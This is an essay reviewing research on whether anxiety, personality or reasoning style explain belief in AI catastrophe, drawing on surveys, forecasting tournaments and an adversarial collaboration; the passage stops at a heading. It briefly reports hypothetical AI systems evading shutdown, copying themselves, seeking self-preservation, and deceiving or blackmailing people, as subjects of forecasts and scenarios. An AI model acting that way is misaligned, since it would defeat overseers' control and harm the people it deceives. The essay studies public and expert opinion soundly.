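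Three things did predict attitudes in that final comparison. Agreeable people liked AI more (0.27), while older people liked it less (-0.17), and so did people with a conspiracy mentality (-0.22). The researchers measured conspiracy mentality, a readiness to suspect secret plots, with statements such as one that the public never hears about many important events. The link with conspiracy mentality gives some support to the idea that suspicion matters, but all the measures together accounted for only 14% of the variation in attitudes. Stein and colleagues interpret agreeableness as reflecting trust in the people behind AI, and conspiracy mentality as reflecting distrust of them. They add that objections to AI are not necessarily unjustified.

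The null result on neuroticism is weaker than it looks because the survey had 298 participants. The true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about -0.18 and 0.04, and a survey of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.14 roughly one time in three.

Online surveys of 367 adults in Germany and 879 in China (nearly all undergraduates) found a correlation of 0.14 between neuroticism and fear of AI in both countries. The fear score came from three questions, on topics including job losses and the destruction of humankind. The match between the two figures is encouraging, but neither is secure. The German correlation was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of correlations they had tested. In China, the link fell just short of significance once they accounted for age, gender and the other personality traits.

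Krägeloh and three colleagues (2025) found that more anxious people tended to have both more negative and more positive views of AI. They surveyed 604 American adults in January 2024, using separate scales for positive and negative views, and tried to avoid strongly emotional wording. Participants also reported their anxiety, depression and stress over the past week. Anxiety correlated more strongly with positive views (0.29) than with negative ones (0.12), and depression and stress showed the same pattern.

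Anxious people did not have fewer positive views of AI, as they should have if anxiety simply made people see AI as a threat. Krägeloh suggests that distress may make people more alert to both AI's benefits and its dangers. Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Agreeing raised the score on all of these scales, so such people would have appeared more anxious, more hostile to AI and more favourable to it at the same time. Krägeloh also cites an earlier finding that people who become anxious without their phone or the internet are slightly more favourable to AI (r = 0.25), so anxious people evidently do not all view technology the same way.

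*On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* (Rahman, AlShakhsi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 316 British and 323 Arab participants in which more neurotic people expressed greater fear of AI. People with a higher need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking hard, were more accepting of AI. This link was with seeing AI's benefits, and a person can see those benefits and still fear a catastrophe. Personality mattered less than the researchers had expected.

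The scenarios in that survey also had little to do with catastrophe. They varied whether people could choose an alternative to AI and whether others had already used it successfully. In the companion paper, Alshakhsi, Almourad and colleagues' *Designing AI to foster acceptance*, the setting was a telecommunications company's customer service chatbot. Someone who dreads using such a chatbot may have no opinion about superintelligence.

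A separate survey asked 281 people in Britain and 281 in the Gulf states how AI affected their well-being. Dolan (2026) reports in *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* that more neurotic people in both groups thought AI did them less good. The researchers could explain 31% of the variation in answers among the British participants and 47% among the Arab participants, far more than Stein and colleagues could. However, those percentages include the effects of every trait, as well as of feeling in control of one's life and feeling competent with AI, which predicted positive views about as well as personality did. The survey also asked about feelings, such as how often AI made people feel lonely or gave them positive emotions. Neurotic people report more unpleasant feelings about most things, so part of the link may arise because the neuroticism and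 AI questions measure some of the same feelings.

### Questions closer to catastrophe

For *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano recruited 402 Americans in June 2023 and had some of them talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes. Participants then said how far they agreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). Most disagreed. People who were less neurotic, less lonely, more agreeable and more familiar with technology tended to view AI's effects on society more favourably.

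The direction of these results fits the view that anxious people fear AI more. But despite the paper's title, the statements did not measure participants' p(doom), and the wording "I worry that" captures a feeling as well as a belief. Guingrich and Graziano also measured personality using a ten-question test, with only two questions per trait.

A survey of 325 people came closer to measuring the belief itself. Participants rated how plausible and how likely they found scenarios, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI becomes better at deceiving people as it becomes more intelligent. The researchers also measured the Dark Triad of personality traits, which are Machiavellianism (a manipulative, cynical approach to other people), psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness) and narcissism.

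Among participants who said they knew something about machine learning, the Dark Triad traits were related to how they judged the risk from these scenarios. Stein and colleagues had found no such link between these traits and general attitudes to AI. People who manipulate others may expect an intelligent machine to do the same. That could be a bias, if they are projecting their own motives onto the machine, or an advantage, if they are quicker to notice a real opportunity for deceit. The result comes from only part of a small sample and is too weak to rely on until another team has repeated it.

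Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a study of beliefs about the end of the world that Matthew Billet and colleagues published in 2026. They surveyed 1,409 American adults, including members of several religious groups and people with no religion. Each participant considered one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random. One kind was technological risk, such as unregulated AI, so roughly 280 people would have answered about it.

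People who thought the end of the world was near rated the risks as more severe and supported more extreme action against them. People who expected humans to cause the end also rated the risks as more severe, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme action. These patterns persisted when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, so anxiety did not fully explain them.

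The study gives mixed support to Thelot's comparison between AI warnings and religious prophecy. Participants who expected the world to end soon tended to take global risks more seriously, as the comparison would suggest. But non-religious participants thought the end was less imminent than religious ones did, and did not see it as a good thing. The researchers did not ask participants whether AI would cause the end of the world.

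### What a small correlation means

A correlation of 0.2 between neuroticism and worry about AI reasonably summarizes the stronger results. The figure of 0.14 from Germany and China is probably a little low, because imprecise questionnaires make correlations look smaller than they are. A standard correction, based on how consistently participants answered the questions on each scale, raises it to about 0.18 in Germany and 0.22 in China.

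At 0.2, the two measures share 4% of their variation (0.2 squared). It may be easier to picture this by dividing people at the median, so that half count as more neurotic and half as less, and doing the same for worry. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, the share of the more neurotic half who are also in the more worried half is:

share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

If the correlation between neuroticism and worry about AI catastrophe is 0.2, about 56% of the more neurotic half of people are more worried than average, compared with 44% of the less neurotic half. Someone who used only this split to guess whether a stranger was more worried than average would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

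| Correlation | Where it comes from | Variation shared | More neurotic or anxious half: above the median in worry | Less neurotic or anxious half: above the median in worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Stein and colleagues, general dislike of AI | 0.5% | 52% | 48% |
| 0.14 | German and Chinese surveys, fear of AI | 2% | 54% | 46% |
| 0.20 | Worked example | 4% | 56% | 44% |
| 0.34 | Hajek and colleagues, AI Anxiety Scale | 12% | 61% | 39% |

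The largest correlation in the table comes from the scale with the most emotional wording. Part of the correlation may therefore come from how the questions are worded, though the surveys also differed in country and year.

A critic could reply that the dispute is about a small, very worried minority rather than everyone above the median, and small correlations do have larger effects at the extremes. If the correlation is 0.2 and the same pattern holds among the most worried 1% of people, about 70% of that group will be more neurotic than the median. Someone who met them might reasonably conclude that they were an anxious group. But about 30% of them would still be less neurotic than the median, and most very neurotic people would not be among the most worried 1%.

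### Which causes which

Even a correlation of 0.5 between anxiety and belief in AI catastrophe would not show that anxiety produces the belief, though that is the simplest explanation. Neuroticism changes slowly in adulthood, and most people had their present temperament long before they heard of superintelligence. An anxious person may notice more threats, remember them better and think them more likely. If so, a person's neuroticism would help explain how they came to fear AI.

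The belief may also cause the distress. A calm person who becomes convinced that AI may kill their children is likely to sleep badly. Suppose 5% of people reach that conclusion for reasons unrelated to temperament, and it then raises their distress by one standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Belief and distress will correlate at about 0.21 across the whole population, the same as in the worked example, even though nobody came to the belief because of anxiety.

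Worry about AI could raise anxiety scores more easily on some questionnaires than on others. Krägeloh's team asked about anxiety over the past week, which a frightening article about AI could easily have raised. Stein and colleagues asked what participants were generally like. A recent fright should affect those answers less, though someone who has worried about AI for years might well have begun to describe themselves as tense.

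People who believe AI could cause a catastrophe report distress, as the PauseAI members whose messages LeCun criticised did. Ivanov, the psychotherapist, thought much less about AI risk while he was too ill to work, so exposure to the subject seems to have kept his worry going. He is also somewhat anxious by nature, which may also explain his worry. None of these people had filled in an anxiety questionnaire before they first heard the argument for AI risk, so an outsider cannot tell whether AI made them anxious or they were already anxious and began to worry about AI too.

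Something else may influence both anxiety and opinions about AI. Age is one candidate. In Krägeloh's survey older people were less anxious (r = -0.37) but had more negative views of AI (r = 0.20). Age therefore hid part of the link between anxiety and negative views, because the people most hostile to AI tended to be old and calm. The correlation among people of the same age can be worked out from the published figures:

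(0.12 − 0.20 × (−0.37)) / √((1 − 0.20²) × (1 − 0.37²)) ≈ 0.21

Controlling for age nearly doubles the correlation between anxiety and negative views of AI, and lowers the correlation between anxiety and positive views from 0.29 to 0.24. So among people of the same age, the more anxious had both more positive and more negative views of AI, to almost the same degree. A third factor can hide a link as well as create one, which is a reason to distrust any single correlation, whichever side it supports.

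Differences in faith in science could also explain a link between anxiety and dislike of AI. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI across many countries, found that a general belief in the benefits of science and technology was the best single predictor of a favourable view of AI, and the most consistent across countries. No single question contributed much, though. Without the one about science, the predictions were about two percentage points worse at telling people with a favourable view of AI from people without one. If people who distrust science are also more anxious, perhaps because they have less control over their lives, anxiety and dislike of AI would go together without either causing the other. Familiarity with technology could work in the same way, since Guingrich and Graziano found that people more familiar with technology viewed AI more favourably.

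A variable that connects a trait to an opinion can be part of how the trait affects the opinion, rather than a rival explanation. *The mediating role of positive orientation* is about a general tendency to think well of oneself, one's life and the future. If neuroticism makes people gloomy about the future in general, and that gloom makes them expect the worst from AI, then neuroticism is still a cause, though an indirect one.

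### How common the worry is

*Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* likens fear of AI catastrophe to paranoid personality disorder. But that disorder affects only a few people in a hundred, so it cannot explain an opinion that half the population holds.

Estimates of how many people worry about AI catastrophe depend heavily on the question. Americans asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 gave a median of about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. When a 2023 poll let Americans choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, about 17% included AI or robots, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 38% for climate change. When another survey asked for the one most likely cause, about 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

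These answers are compatible because the first question measures how large people think the risk is, and the others measure how it ranks against other risks. A person who gives AI a 15% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a 20% chance will not name AI as the most likely cause. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible can still choose AI when a pollster asks for three causes.

How much of the fear of AI a disorder could explain depends on the wording of the survey question, because the wording affects how many people say they hold the view. If a disorder affects 3% of adults and we assume, very generously to the critic, that all of them fear AI, the disorder could explain at most a fraction of the cases equal to 3% divided by the percentage of adults who hold the view.

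| What respondents said | Share of Americans | Most that a disorder affecting 3% could explain |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 15% or more | about 50% | 6% of those who said so |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 17% | 18% |
| AI is the single likeliest cause | 4% | 75% |

So the argument works well against a claim about the general public but badly against a claim about the few who put AI above every other danger. In practice the disorder would explain far less than 75% of those few, since most people with a paranoid disorder presumably worry about something else, but the poll alone does not show this. The argument also fails against explanations that appeal to ordinary anxiety, because neuroticism is not rare, and half of all people are above the median by definition.

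Pollsters can also get different answers depending on whether they offer a list of possible causes. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked respondents to name, without seeing a list, the three factors most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Such a question counts only people who think of AI unprompted, so it should produce a lower figure for AI than a list that includes it. The answers show which dangers are on people's minds, but not how likely they would consider an AI catastrophe if asked.

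A broad question about AI can make worry about catastrophe look more common than a narrow one would. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools for better reasoning, asked 403 people about 16 possible concerns about AI. Three-quarters of them had an average level of concern above "somewhat concerned". But the 16 included data centres' use of electricity and water and children's access to inappropriate material, so a participant could reach that average without fearing extinction. The survey also tested the effect of wording, in a way other pollsters could copy, by randomly giving 200 participants a one-sentence definition of each concern and the other 203 a fuller description.

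In Billet's survey, nearly one in three participants expected the world to end within their lifetime. He calls the belief "surprisingly common across America" in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*. His team recruited from several religious groups, so the share may be different in the country as a whole, and few of those people may have had AI in mind. Still, the belief is evidently too common to be a symptom of a rare illness.

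The polls in the table are at least two years old, and the share of people who fear extinction from AI may have grown since. If it has, a rare disorder would be an even less likely explanation for the fear, but the fear would not be more accurate, since large majorities have been wrong about risks before.

### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful study would begin before people encountered the argument. Researchers could recruit students who had signed up for an introductory course on AI safety, and similar students who had signed up for another technical course. Before the courses began, all the students would complete a neuroticism questionnaire, report their distress over the past two weeks, and give their p(doom) and their view of science in general. They would answer the same questions every three months for two years.

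If temperament produces the belief, students who were more neurotic at the start should raise their p(doom) more than their classmates after the same lectures. If the belief produces the distress, p(doom) should rise before distress does, even among students who began calm. If distrust of science causes both, the link between anxiety and p(doom) should largely disappear when the researchers compare students who trusted science equally at the start.

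The study would need about 400 students on the AI safety course to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 among them, and about 1,600 to detect one of 0.07. One course is unlikely to have that many, so several universities would have to take part.

Following people over time cannot rule out a cause that nobody measured. A trial could address this by changing people's anxiety directly. Researchers would recruit people with high anxiety and a high p(doom), then randomly assign half to a course of therapy that never mentioned AI and half to receive the same therapy three months later. Suppose the therapy made the first group much calmer. If their average p(doom) fell from 30% to 15% while the waiting group's stayed at 30%, that would be strong evidence that anxiety had been sustaining the belief. If the first group's average also stayed at 30%, anxiety would be a poor explanation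 for their belief, at least by the time they joined the trial.

A lottery could test the opposite direction, whether learning about AI risk makes people anxious. Where an AI safety course has more suitable applicants than places, the organisers could draw names and ask winners and losers about their sleep, mood and p(doom) six months later. If the winners had a higher p(doom) and slept worse than the losers, the course would have caused both.

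## Whether concerned and sceptical experts reason differently

Most people who answered the surveys on personality and AI had probably never studied a detailed argument for AI catastrophe. AI researchers and experienced forecasters have had more chance to, yet some of them put the risk hundreds of times higher than others do. This gap might come from differences in their cognitive style, in whom they trust, or in their assumptions about AI.

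### A tournament that persuaded almost nobody

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest in which 169 people spent four months of 2022 forecasting dangers to humanity. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The contest rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

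The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear war and disease, so part of the gap may reflect a general readiness to expect disaster. But that readiness cannot explain why the gap was much wider for AI.

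Some readers blamed the quality of the debate. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments about AI before, and that a few months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other topics. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

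In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and far more discussion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. A shorter account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025.

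The 11 sceptics came from the earlier tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Most were recommended by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for the project, or by the wider effective altruism community.

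Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with somebody from the other group, usually with a moderator. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and could question experts from organisations including DeepMind.

Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The strict definition required humanity to die out, or its population or economy to collapse to a tiny fraction of today's size and stay there for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled over billions of living people would not count, although many people who fear AI catastrophe have something like that in mind.

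| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

After the long discussion, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but little of this change came from the debate. Three of the six said that the response of governments and the public to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4, had encouraged them. Another had moved some probability from extinction to a takeover by AI, which the definition excluded.

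People who take part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects often keep their opinions too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried one, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. So the continued disagreement over AI does not by itself suggest that either group was unusually closed-minded.

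Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons for the disagreement between the concerned and sceptical groups: they might have misunderstood each other, expected different things from AI by 2030, expected different things from it in the longer term, or disagreed about how to judge evidence of any kind.

The researchers found moderate evidence that the two groups had not misunderstood each other. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of its opponents' arguments closely resembled the opponents' own. Both lists of sceptical arguments, for example, included the difficulty of killing every human. But the researchers judged the resemblance themselves, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them. A stricter test would ask outside judges to guess which summaries came from people who held the view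 and which came from their opponents.

### What would change each group's mind

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 cruxes, questions whose answers would change the mind of one side or the other. They turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if it happened. The table gives the median answers for five of the questions.

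| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: catastrophe forecast if it does | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: catastrophe forecast if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
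| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The question in the top row did the most to bring the groups together. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find those abilities. One pair of participants, under the pseudonyms Yael and Blake, shows how little even this would settle. Yael gave a 22.9% chance of catastrophe and Blake 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the abilities, the gap would grow to about 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If they did not, it would shrink to 19.2. Combining the two participants' estimates gives about a 22% chance that evaluators find them, so the expected gap is:

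0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

The answer would therefore be expected to remove about one point out of nearly 23, mostly because the concerned participant would become less worried if the danger signs did not appear.

The sceptics' small expected changes follow partly from their low forecasts. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is a 20% chance of soon raising that to 1%, because that possibility alone would justify a forecast of 0.2% today. To be consistent, a person with a very low forecast must therefore also think that alarming evidence is unlikely. They need not ignore such evidence if it appears, and the median sceptic would have raised their forecast tenfold if evaluators had found the abilities.

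The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If alignment researchers were reassured, the concerned group's median forecast would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. This could be conformity, as critics who speak of bubbles would expect. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants took a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence. Both groups gave weight to their peers' views, so the result gives no reason to think only the worried are influenced by their peers.

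The sceptics gave the mathematical breakthrough in the bottom row twice the probability that the concerned group did, so they did not expect less of AI in every respect. Neither group thought it would change the risk much. The median concerned participant would have put the risk at 20% with such a breakthrough and about 24% without it.

These conditional answers are unstable. Participants answered one question twice, spending about ten minutes on it the first time and an hour the second. It asked how likely catastrophe would be if two AI disasters of increasing size happened. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 37% to 17%.

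### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed about one important step in the argument. The concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics a 90% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

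The sceptics expected a delay because a few important tasks might still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. Robots might also lag behind software, and AI might run short of useful training data. Societies might decide not to use AI widely, or find it too expensive. Concerned participants replied that AI could speed up its own development, and could act in the physical world by paying, deceiving or blackmailing people. A person could change their mind about any of these points without becoming calmer or more anxious.

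Concerned and sceptical experts gave much closer forecasts when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in how people rate their own lives.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
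| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each median can come from a different person. Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one such outcome and the sceptics 30%.

The two groups agree less than those two figures suggest, because participants could reach them by expecting different disasters. A sceptic might arrive at 30% mainly by expecting centuries of misuse and misery. The groups' forecasts of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 were still far apart, at 12% for the concerned participants and 0.02% for the sceptics.

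Even so, temperament does not easily explain these answers. People who could not bear to think about a terrible future would be unlikely to give it a 30% chance, and people convinced that doom was coming would be unlikely to think humanity would probably avoid such a future for a thousand years. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and several others found their own low figures worrying.

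### Long arguments and slow change

The two groups trusted different kinds of evidence, and this is the finding that bears most directly on cognitive style. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Sceptics doubted that such arguments helped much in predicting the future, and tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. One sceptic said that theories usually fail when tested against reality unless they have a solid basis in something like mathematics.

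The two groups also used different historical comparisons. Many sceptics looked at how long earlier technologies had taken to spread, and at past alarms such as the Y2K computer bug. Concerned participants thought of the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species hundreds of thousands of years old, while concerned participants thought it was that humans would survive alongside something much cleverer than they are.

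The table of cruxes fits this description. A theoretical solution to alignment would have cut the concerned group's median forecast from 25% to 2%, but would not have changed the median sceptic's forecast. A practical demonstration of dangerous abilities would have raised the median sceptic's forecast tenfold.

A concerned participant under the pseudonym Teshi pointed out that both groups used long chains of reasoning, so the groups do not simply differ in whether they trust such chains. Sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, while concerned participants listed the things that must go right for it to survive.

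Suppose there are four items on each list, and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it. The sceptic calculates:

chance of extinction = 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

The concerned participant calculates:

chance of survival = 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%, so chance of extinction ≈ 94%

The two calculations use the same kind of reasoning but reach opposite conclusions. They differ on what happens if nothing in particular intervenes. A general distrust of long arguments would be a reason to doubt both calculations, and wouldn't resolve that difference.

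Rosenberg and colleagues drew their conclusions about reasoning from the forecasts, forum posts and calls of 22 people. They did not test anyone's cognitive style, and they do not know whether the same people would differ in the same way on other subjects. A researcher could find out by collecting old predictions from several fields, each based on a theoretical argument with several steps, removing identifying details, and asking both groups how much they trust the arguments. If concerned participants trusted the arguments more whatever the subject, they would have a distinct cognitive style. Comparing their answers with what happened would show whether that style made them more or less accurate.

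### Deadlines, emails and personality

Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that the groups may have differed in personality, though nobody had completed a personality questionnaire. The sceptics spent longer on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and communicated a great deal by email, so they may have been more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned group might be more open to experience. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project lists both ideas as topics for future research.

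There are more ordinary explanations for the emails and deadlines. Superforecasters have practice at answering long lists of questions on time, and this group had already completed a four-month tournament for the same institute. The organisers had also chosen sceptics who stood out in that tournament for careful written reasons and a cooperative manner. Because these sceptics were selected partly for good work, their conscientiousness reveals little about sceptics in general. Participants could decide how much time to give, and the institute paid them for up to ten hours a week, which may have appealed more to some than to others.

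The way participants were recruited is a more serious problem for any comparison between the groups. Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were specialists, many of them from a community that already took AI risk seriously. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from their training, profession or friends rather than their views on AI. This includes the difference in preference for theory, since forecasting tournaments reward people for looking up how often similar events have happened, while AI safety researchers spend much of their time thinking about systems that do not exist yet.

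To separate these explanations, researchers would need superforecasters who are worried about AI and AI safety researchers who are not. They would also need far more than 11 people in each group. With groups that small, a difference would have had to be about 1.25 standard deviations for even a proper personality test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A difference that large would put the average member of one group above roughly 89% of the other.

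Critics of AI fear also do not usually mention conscientiousness or openness. Rosenberg and colleagues did not suggest that the concerned group was more anxious, suspicious or neurotic. They did not measure those traits either, so the project does not rule out such differences.

### Whose forecasts came true

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament were known. The institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate overall. Both did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public.

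On the questions about AI, however, both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the results AI achieved on three standard tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
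| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Dividing the specialists' probability for each of the four results by the superforecasters' gives a ratio between 2 and 4. If the results were independent, the ratios could be multiplied to give about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour. But they were far from independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all four, so the combined ratio is probably closer to 2 or 3 to 1. This evidence also concerns only how fast AI would improve, and someone who was right about that could still be wrong about whether AI will escape human control.

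On climate technology, forecasters who expected faster change were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, specialists by more. Assuming that the world changes slowly therefore made forecasts about hydrogen more accurate, although it made forecasts about AI less accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, which suited those rules.

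The Forecasting Research Institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their forecasts of various risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero for all of them. The most worried forecasters were neither more nor less accurate than the others, which is evidence against the idea that fear of catastrophe comes with generally poor judgment. The result applies only to the tournament's participants, who included few if any of the people in the concerned group of 2023.

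Most of the cruxes and many of the remaining tournament questions will not be settled until 2030, but larger groups of experts can be studied before then. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) has set up a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who answer questions roughly every month. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports which AI risks 272 international experts thought deserved priority. Panels of this size could include enough worried and unworried members of the same profession for a fair comparison, if the organisers added a test of reasoning or personality.

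### Tools and agents

A survey of 111 AI experts, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), suggests that experts also disagree because many sceptics do not know the arguments. The experts' opinions formed two clusters. The first reflects a view of AI as a controllable tool. People who said that future AI systems would have no goals of their own also tended to say that developers could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophic risk was overstated. The second reflects a view of AI as an agent that may escape control. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to say that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

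These are clusters of opinions, and individual experts did not divide so neatly. In the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks were overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they thought the danger was real but smaller than the headlines suggest. The opinions within each cluster may also go together more for logical reasons than because of personality, since anyone who thinks AI will never have goals has little reason to expect it to resist being switched off.

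Field asked how well the experts knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, with a correlation of -0.23. That accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, though Field describes lack of familiarity as strongly correlated with lower concern.

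A handful of safety researchers could have produced most of it. Their published average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from just seven people. On a scale from 1 to 5, those seven gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. From these figures, being a safety researcher has a correlation of about -0.4 with agreeing that the risks are overstated. If it also has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing about instrumental convergence, which is plausible for people who study the subject, the two together would produce:

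-0.4 × 0.5 = -0.2

That is nearly the whole of the reported correlation, even if knowing the theory made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Reading about AI safety may make people worried, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That may be true of many machine-learning researchers, but it cannot explain the sceptics in the 2023 project, who spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments, summarised them well and remained unconvinced.

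Field does offer some support for a difference in approach. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about practical machine-learning methods. He compares this with the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical one, which considers what very advanced systems might do. This distinction resembles the contrast between demonstrations and theory in the adversarial collaboration. But here too the concerned participants had different jobs from the less concerned ones, and about 90% of the 1,090 experts Field emailed did not respond. Those with strong opinions about AI safety may have been more willing to take part.

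The survey also included an experiment in which Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings and asked for their opinions before and afterwards. Three were warnings: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of alignment, the technologist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner with a vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction or human-level AI. Participants found Russell's the most convincing. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

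Field takes this as a sign of firmly held worldviews, and suggests that some people may have been defensive. The experiment was too small to show that. 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading. If people's answers before and after reading had a correlation of 0.8, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two readings only if it was at least about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. That would be a large effect for a passage that takes less than five minutes to read, especially among experts who may have heard its main points before.

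## Who changes their mind after hearing the arguments

Field's short readings barely changed the views of the experts in his survey. Researchers and campaigners have tried similar arguments on blog readers, paid survey participants and a lecture audience, and these groups usually became slightly more worried on average. The arguments may have persuaded them, but people also change their answers to please the person asking, or because they have forgotten the number they gave minutes earlier. Most of the experiments cannot distinguish persuasion from these other causes.

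### Essays, articles and videos

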